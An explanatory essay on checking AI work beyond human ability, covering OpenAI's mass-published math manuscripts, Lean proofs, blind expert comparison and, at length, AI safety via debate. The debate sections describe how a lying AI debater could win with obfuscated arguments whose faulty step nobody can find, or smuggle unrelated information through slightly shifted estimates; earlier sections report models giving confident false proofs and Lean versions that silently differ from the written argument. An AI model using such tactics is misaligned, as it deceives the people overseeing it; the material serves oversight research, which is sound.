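Unsolved problems have no answer key. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to them after its models had saturated its mathematics benchmarks. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of them. The company claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372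 and special cases of another 27%.

The human baseline on an unsolved problem is zero, so an AI can beat it with one correct proof. That proof is no evidence that the AI's other manuscripts are correct, so somebody has to check each one.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit caught the problems, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

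Few mathematicians can judge any given manuscript, and even they may struggle. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed notable to him, and only one had a computer-checked proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list but could not make sense of the paper. He said he would have binned it as a journal editor. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already on sale, which called one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. The model may have found a mistake or failed to follow the argument, and a reader who can't follow the argument either can't tell which.

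The blogger thezvi (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model must be good at checking its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. The argument has some force, particularly for the famous problems, but it depends on how much mathematicians have read. If 70 of the 722 manuscripts contained a serious error and mathematicians had carefully checked 5% of them, they would have found three or four. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

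An AI's confidence in a proof is, by itself, weak evidence that the proof is correct. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then entered a model still in training. The company thought at least six of the model's proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without experts.

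The model behind the October manuscripts is much stronger, so two in ten is not a fair estimate of its reliability. A better estimate would come from the roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI published nothing. If the model reported that it couldn't solve most of them, its claims of success are good evidence that its proofs are correct. If it produced thousands of false proofs that OpenAI then filtered out, the reliability of the published proofs depends heavily on the filter. At least some prompts told the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if it was "open", which may have made it less likely to report failure. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

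### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics has a check that doesn't need an expert to follow the argument. People, and now AI systems, can write definitions, theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. A proof that passes establishes the theorem as written in Lean, provided it adds no extra assumptions and doesn't use the "sorry" keyword, which leaves a step unproved. This holds no matter who or what wrote the proof, or how persuasive or readable it is.

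A Lean proof is a far stronger guarantee than a human baseline or an expert's approval, and it applies to a single result. About 42% of the main results in the October release had one. The withdrawn manuscripts did not, as thezvi points out. OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it published ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It called the October manuscripts raw research data and warned that those without Lean proofs might have faults.

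Lean cannot check whether the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted proved. If the Lean definition of a "solution" accidentally rules out every possible solution, then any claim about all solutions is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A person has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that they matched, according to Leech and colleagues. This comparison can be much easier than reading the proof, because a theorem may take a few lines to state and hundreds of pages to prove.

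Lean also does not check the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a school-level example to show how a Lean proof can differ from the written one. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the written proof is still wrong.

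Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours went to formalising and verifying it. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest statement in the Lean code needs five, so it is a weaker result. A bound involving the pressure also differs between the paper and the code, in both its formula and the argument for it.

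Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong, and that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the result stands, but the Lean code doesn't verify the argument that mathematicians study in the paper. This matters because mathematicians usually want the ideas in a proof as much as the fact that the theorem is true.

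Better translation software would help up to a point. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do. Their result concerns every possible text, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one theorem with its Lean version.

Sometimes outsiders have neither a formal proof nor a paper to examine. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. For now, everyone else has to rely on the committee's judgment and OpenAI's claim.

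### Comparing work blind

Most professional work can't be written in Lean and has no single right answer. One way to keep a human baseline is to have experts compare a person's work with a model's. *GDPval*, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. An experienced professional and a model each do the same task, and other professionals in that occupation choose the better result without knowing who made it. In the original study the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

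The method needs no answer key, and it can show when a model's work is better than the professional's. Hiding the source also stops graders from favouring work by other people. But the method still measures what experts prefer, and a mistake that the graders overlook doesn't lower the model's score. Graders agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence.

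### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how well people and AI systems work as a team, mainly because they fear that testing AI against people steers developers towards replacing workers. Their proposal also bears on accuracy. When an AI system recommends and a person decides, they would measure "override quality", or whether the person overrules the system at the right times. The person in the 90%-and-70% example needs this skill, and neither score measures it.

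One proposed study would start with real software problems and compare four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people taking turns with AI. Researchers would record how often participants accepted or overruled the AI's suggestions and how often they were right to. They would also test participants without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything.

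There is some evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, including a 2024 study cited by Kulveit and colleagues in which they jointly reached 89–96% accuracy when assessing systematic reviews of medical evidence. But developers can't judge how well a team will do from the AI system's solo score. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that making a system as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex system will fail.

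Such tests are slow and expensive, and their results are noisy because participants differ in their skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three levels of testing. Ordinary benchmarks would screen every system cheaply, simulated users would help developers try out designs, and real participants would test systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases and tiredness, which both affect whether someone notices an error.

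Measuring override quality also requires ground truth, because the experimenter has to know which overrulings were justified. The result can guide people on new questions of the same kind. Researchers can't directly measure override quality on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether an unreadable proof is sound.

### The baseline as a floor

A human baseline is still useful as a minimum standard. An AI system that scores below a hospital's doctors on a fair test of a task they do now is a poor candidate to replace them, however good its answers look. A score above theirs removes that objection, but the hospital still needs to know which cases the system gets wrong, how much harm those errors do, and whether anyone will catch them.

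The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Ten doctors who are each wrong 10% of the time will usually be wrong about different patients, and a colleague may notice the mistake. A single system with the same error rate may repeat one mistake at every hospital that uses it. The floor should therefore apply separately to cases where mistakes are serious, because a system can have a good average and still score poorly on them.

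A floor of this kind stays useful after models pass it, because a later version may do worse on some types of case. The hospital can detect this by rerunning the test, provided the questions haven't leaked into the training data. But the floor requires people who can do the task and whose work someone can mark, and there were no such people for the problems in OpenAI's manuscripts.

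## How a debate works and why honesty is meant to win

A debate doesn't need a person who can do the task, only a judge who can follow an argument about the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method at OpenAI and described it as a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
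4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, for example to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Neither debater has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. A debater may argue that the question is too hard to settle, and the judge should reward that argument if the opponent cannot show otherwise.

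The game is mainly a training method. Two copies of one model debate many questions, and the developer reinforces the winning behavior, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

### Why lying should lose

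Irving and colleagues base the method on the single claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. They treat it as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Suppose an honest debater beats a liar 70% of the time, and each side wins half the time when both are honest or both lie. Honesty then raises a debater's chance of winning from 30% to 50% against an honest opponent and from 50% to 70% against a liar, so training should push both debaters towards it. Once both are honest, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The judge is wrong in 30% of debates between an honest debater and a liar, but there would be few such debates after successful training.

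If the honest debater won only 40% of the time, the same reasoning would favour lying. An average win rate above 50% isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy on every question, because a debater that can recognise the questions on which lies succeed can lie on those and be honest on the rest.

Irving and colleagues also describe how training could go round in circles. Both debaters become honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then starts lying again and beats the other.

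### From a disputed answer to one fact

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check.

The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. The debate should therefore end when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, not when the judge first feels confident.

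The exchange leaves out nearly everything that matters in choosing a holiday, such as the beaches in Bali and the summer weather in Alaska. It follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons that line ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses. One line can be enough because each debater gives their strongest reply. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, a novice who can't judge the moves in a professional game of Go can still count the score at the end and learn who probably plays better.

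A debater also loses if the opponent refutes just one of its points, even if the others were good. This rule keeps debates short, but judges may find it unnatural, especially when the remaining points are persuasive.

Counting prime numbers shows the narrowing more exactly. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

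| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could have put the false prime somewhere else, but her halves have to add up to her total, so she had to make a false claim about some number. If her original count had been right, she could have given the true count at every step, and Bob would have had no error to find.

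The judge only adds pairs of numbers and tests one number at the end. Thirty halvings reduce a range of about a billion numbers to one. The debaters have the hard job, because Bob must know the true count in each half to pick the right half.

### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate how far a debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, n. When n is 100, a program that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, so only the first is practical.

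The problems that such a judge can solve alone form the class P. With an adviser's help, the judge can also handle the class NP, the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check quickly. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can fit its exams into one week without clashes. Trying every timetable could take longer than the age of the universe, but if the adviser produces one that works, the judge can check it in minutes.

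When an adviser says that no such timetable exists, there is generally no known short proof to check. An opponent solves this problem, because if Alice says there is no timetable, Bob can win by producing one. If Bob would have found any timetable that existed, his failure to produce one shows that Alice is right.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. The school might ask for a timetable that it can repair whichever combination of teachers falls ill. Alice proposes a timetable, Bob names the absent teachers, Alice proposes a repair, and the judge checks the result. In symbols, Alice is right if

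∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1

This means that for question q, Alice can choose a timetable x such that, whatever set of absences y Bob chooses, she can choose a repair z that the judge H accepts.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include counting the primes in a huge range and playing Go perfectly with a limit on turns. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

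Irving and colleagues compare each of these classes to a way of training AI. P corresponds to learning from answers that people supply, NP to reinforcement learning in which people judge a finished answer, and PSPACE to debate. If the comparison holds, debate could let people supervise answers they can neither produce nor check directly.

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning a debater with a winning move always finds it. With ten options at each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, so real systems can't be guaranteed to find the winning move. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, but designers can't tailor human judges in the same way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

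Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. They construct problems in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, although if the same debaters cooperated, they would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also think an AI system's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge that people lack than computing power, which the complexity argument assumes.

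### Cross-examination

Even a short debate may leave the judge with a lot to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge can read and still decide correctly. They count only what the judge reads, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

The main technique is cross-examination. The question is expressed as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two inputs of 0 or 1 into one output. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Everyone knows how the gates connect. Alice, who claims that the final output is 0, writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate where her value is wrong given its inputs.

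Take a circuit with inputs 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 is an OR of the first two inputs, gate 2 is an OR of the last two, and gate 3 is an AND of gates 1 and 2. All three gates should output 1. To reach a final output of 0, Alice could write the correct values for gates 1 and 2 and a 0 for gate 3, but Bob would point to gate 3, since 1 AND 1 is 1. She could write 0 for gate 1 instead, which makes gate 3 consistent, but then Bob would point to gate 1, since 1 OR 0 is 1. Any set of values that ends in 0 has an error at one gate or more, and Bob can point to it.

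The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, which takes log₂(size) bits for a circuit with that many gates. Three more bits give Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs. The total is

log₂(size) + 3

or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

The debaters could instead start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach one the judge can look up. The judge then reads one bit for each layer of the circuit, plus one for that input. If the 1,024 gates form one long chain, this takes 1,025 bits, so cross-examination leaves the judge far less to read.

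The technique works on ordinary debates too, because the judge's decision is a computation. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of that computation and Bob points to an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. A judge can't do much better on a question where every bit of the input might matter, because it takes about log₂(n) bits to identify one of n positions.

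Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20 is roughly the minimum their proof allows, and the judge may need more. If the judge's decision takes a circuit of a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 bits. That is still very few, but the bits are values in a circuit that everyone knows, and nobody has such a circuit for how a person decides whether an economic argument is sound. The researchers also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether judges of debates between real language models could read so few bits.

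Cross-examination can force a correct verdict without controlling what else the judge learns from the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a version in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and loses a challenge only if her estimate is too far off. She can therefore shift her estimates slightly up or down and still win. These shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the holiday debate, Alice might win with true statements that all happen to promote the same airline. Holland and colleagues propose comparing her estimates across several rounds to catch consistent shifts, but this gives the judge more work.

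### The image experiments

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few of its pixels. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels.

One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose freely but not falsify, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits seemed more likely. The researchers used a search program instead of trained debaters. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them.

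In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. The researchers ran a game for each of the nine false digits on every image, and counted an image as a success only if the honest debater won all nine. They also tried a version in which the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so the liar could switch digits during the game.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar can switch |
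|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With six pixels, debate cut the judge's errors from about 41% to 11%. With four pixels, most of the benefit disappeared when the liar could switch claims, so making debaters commit to one claim seems to matter a lot.

Even the better debater can lose if the rules exclude the decisive evidence. The lies that succeeded were mostly about eights and nines, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept an honest debater from showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

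They also tried a game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They report that lying was extremely difficult. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye and Bob says it is grass, Bob also has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The games were informal, so there is no reported success rate.

The control condition in the MNIST experiment used random pixels, so the gain might come from having someone who has seen the image choose the evidence, with or without an opponent. A follow-up in 2026 tested this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser picks the label and all the evidence. It divided each image into 36 cells and revealed four. The adviser and the first debater could choose any label, and the researchers measured how often each chose the right one. The table gives results for MNIST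 and for pictures of clothing that the researchers altered to remove simple brightness clues.

| | Digits | Altered clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on random cells: consultancy | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Judge trained on random cells: debate | 95.3% | 73.6% |
| Same judge, averaged over all sets of four cells | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Judge trained for the game: consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Judge trained for the game: best debate version | 94.1% | 76.2% |

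Debate did much better than consultancy when the judge had learned only from random cells. The adviser could search for unusual combinations of cells that fooled this judge, and an opponent made them harder to exploit. But averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells, with no opponent, did almost as well as debate. Once the judge had trained on the evidence that an adviser or debaters select, debate had no clear advantage.

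These results weaken the MNIST experiment as evidence for the complexity argument, since one adviser did about as well as two debaters, but they don't show that opponents are useless elsewhere. The trained judges learned from the true labels, which people won't have for the questions debate is meant to settle. The debaters also showed pixels without explaining them, so they couldn't do any reasoning for the judge. And four random pieces of an image often reveal something about what it shows, but you can rarely answer a question about a book's plot from four random lines.

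### What the argument assumes

The debaters have to be about equally strong. If Alice is much more capable, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally strong, but the order of play can still favour one side. In the four-pixel game where the liar could switch, the honest debater won 68% of the time when going second and 51% when going first. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously or playing each debate in both orders. Equal strength is not enough if Alice can build an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose faulty step even a capable opponent can't find.

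The judge has to be reliable on the small questions where debates end, and a good average is not enough. There are 31 primes from 0 to 127. Suppose the judge classifies every number in that range correctly except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. The judge is right about more than 99% of the numbers, but Alice can claim 32 primes and put the false one at 91. Bob will trace the error to 91, and the judge will side with Alice. Bob could still win if the rules let him reply with the two factors, but then the judge has to get the multiplication right. With human judges, Alice could steer the debate toward conclusions they already want to believe.

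Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage in training. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with only d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. When a system learns from labelled answers instead, good methods can bring its error rate close to the share of wrong labels. The constructed problems are worst cases, so they don't predict how often real training would go wrong.

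UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees about exploration among the things that debate needs. Exploration matters because training can only reward strategies that the debaters try. If neither debater ever attempts the refutation that would expose a lie, the debater who tells it keeps winning.

The answer also has to depend on parts the judge can check. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the coin. Unfamiliar concepts are a less obvious problem. Debaters disputing a long proof might narrow their disagreement to one logical step between statements the judge doesn't understand. A careful judge may still see whether the conclusion follows, but Irving and colleagues are unsure how well people would do this, or whether it would work for informal reasoning.

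Many claims rest on a large body of evidence, no single piece of which settles the matter. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, design a debate for some of these claims. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that standard, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of choosing one she is wrong about. The debate then continues on that paper, and Alice has to break down her claim about it in turn.

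With three levels like this, Bob has about a 1 in 64 chance of following errors all the way down. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas checking every branch would mean looking at 99³, or nearly a million, small claims. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, although Bob's success is very likely rather than certain.

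The method works only when no single error can overturn the conclusion. If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that her case is this fragile. Alice would therefore lose even if all 50 papers were sound and the claim was true, unless she could find an argument that one error would not overturn.

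## Arguments too long or tangled to refute

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could always pick the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong, because he knew the true count in each half. In other debates, he may be certain that her conclusion is false but not know which of her steps is wrong. Alice can deliberately produce such obfuscated arguments even if she doesn't know where the error is. These arguments undermine the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

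### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after trying the 2018 method on physics questions with people as both debaters and judges. Judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning but also get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated questions would be hard for them.

The researchers changed the rules to block some ordinary tricks that dishonest debaters used. Some dodged questions, so each debater had to state a set of claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Others said something vague and decided later what it had meant, so the researchers added cross-examination. A developer can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and question the copy later. For human debaters, one solution was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that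 statement.

None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

### Building an argument with a hidden fault

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it is the product of two smaller numbers, but nobody has published them. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can run a quick test to show that she is wrong. She then divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor. The security of a widely used form of encryption depends on finding such factors being impractical.

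Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat a debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake in his proof is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor shows very little.

The physics arguments had no such giveaway. To build one, Alice picks a smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer, and then defends both points in the same way.

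Logic shows why this hides the fault so well. To defend a statement S, Alice can pick another statement T, which is about as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

1. If T is true, then S is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then S is true.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply S. If S is true, both claims are true. If S is false, exactly one is false, which is claim 1 if T is true and claim 2 if T is false. Alice can split each claim again with a new T, which doubles the number of claims without adding a second false one. If S is false, after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and one is false. She doesn't know which, because she doesn't know which of her Ts are true.

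### What the judge sees

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If each step is 99% likely to be sound and the errors are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰). Yet a judge who inspects one step will find nothing wrong 99% of the time.

| Chance that each step is sound | Chance that all 100 are sound | Chance that ten steps picked at random are all sound |
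|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% |

A judge who checks ten steps will usually find no errors, whichever row applies. The same is true if Alice's argument is certainly false because exactly one of its 100 steps is wrong, since ten random steps will miss that one 90% of the time.

When Alice defends a flawed argument that is too long or tangled to refute, Bob, the honest critic, can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that these chances add up. Alice replies that the chances are much smaller than he thinks. Both can say exactly the same things when Alice's argument is sound and Bob is lying. If the judge sides with the critic in such cases, he rejects long arguments that are sound, but siding with the defender means accepting obfuscated ones.

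Distrusting long arguments wouldn't help, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was expanded. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, which was probably too much to ask. Experts often know the answer through concepts and instincts that come from experience, which an explanation for a layperson has to replace with many small steps.

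One reader suggested that Bob could start a second debate about whether Alice's argument is too long or tangled to refute. The reply was that Bob's reasons for thinking so may be hard to justify to the judge. For example, he may have solved enough physics problems to feel that her approach makes things messy, but be unable to prove it.

This evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano gave no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the faults. It was less clear that the tactic added much in unstructured debates, where dishonest debaters already had many others. Barnes was more tentative in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, where she thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims and that the honest debaters could have built more robust arguments from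 independent lines of evidence.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn them. Doubly-efficient debate is a method for arguments that the debaters can search completely, and prover-estimator debate is for robust ones.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 complexity result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires only a feasible amount of computation from the honest side. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, and the judge reads only the step that Bob disputes.

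Bob can find the fault without any special insight by going through the steps in order. Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails because ruling out every possible factor in writing would take her more than 10³⁰⁰ lines. The proof that the number is not prime is short enough to write down.

The theorem covers any question that can be settled by a procedure with T steps, some of which may require a human judgement. The honest debater can always win with work proportional to T × log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater's work and the judge's.

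People often disagree about a judgement, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of its methods. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is clearly flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

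Small errors in many judgements can add up, so this version also assumes that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × ε. The number of human judgements grows with K². The theorem guarantees the honest side a win in only 60% of debates, so the protocol has to be repeated and the majority verdict taken.

The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100, or about 20 million, judgements to settle a single objection, so the protocol isn't practical as written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

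The bigger limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may have an argument that is short in its own terms but far too long to produce in a form humans can check. If the human version needs the cube of the number of steps, an argument of 1,000 steps becomes one of a billion. Researchers originally hoped that debaters would have to unpack only a small part of such an argument, but doubly-efficient debate doesn't allow this.

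The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judgements are wrong on some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) seeks similar guarantees from a single AI system. According to Li and colleagues, this works when the result holds even if a small share of the judgements are wrong, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, which human judgements presumably don't.

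### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to unpacking only part of an argument. Bob no longer has to find the faulty step. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few smaller claims.
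3. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They break down that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob's error in each round is the difference between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human judgement. If Bob is off in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to his error, and if he is off in the other direction, she loses points. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer fits Bob's first estimate.

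Return to the argument with 100 steps, and suppose that exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one step is wrong and that it could equally well be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance at all. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01. If it is the false one, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

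0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice also gains zero on average if she says that 99% is too high, so her false argument earns her nothing, even though nobody found the false step. If she knew which step was false, she could gain 0.99 by pointing to it. The method therefore still depends on evenly matched debaters, as Irving notes in a comment on the 2025 post.

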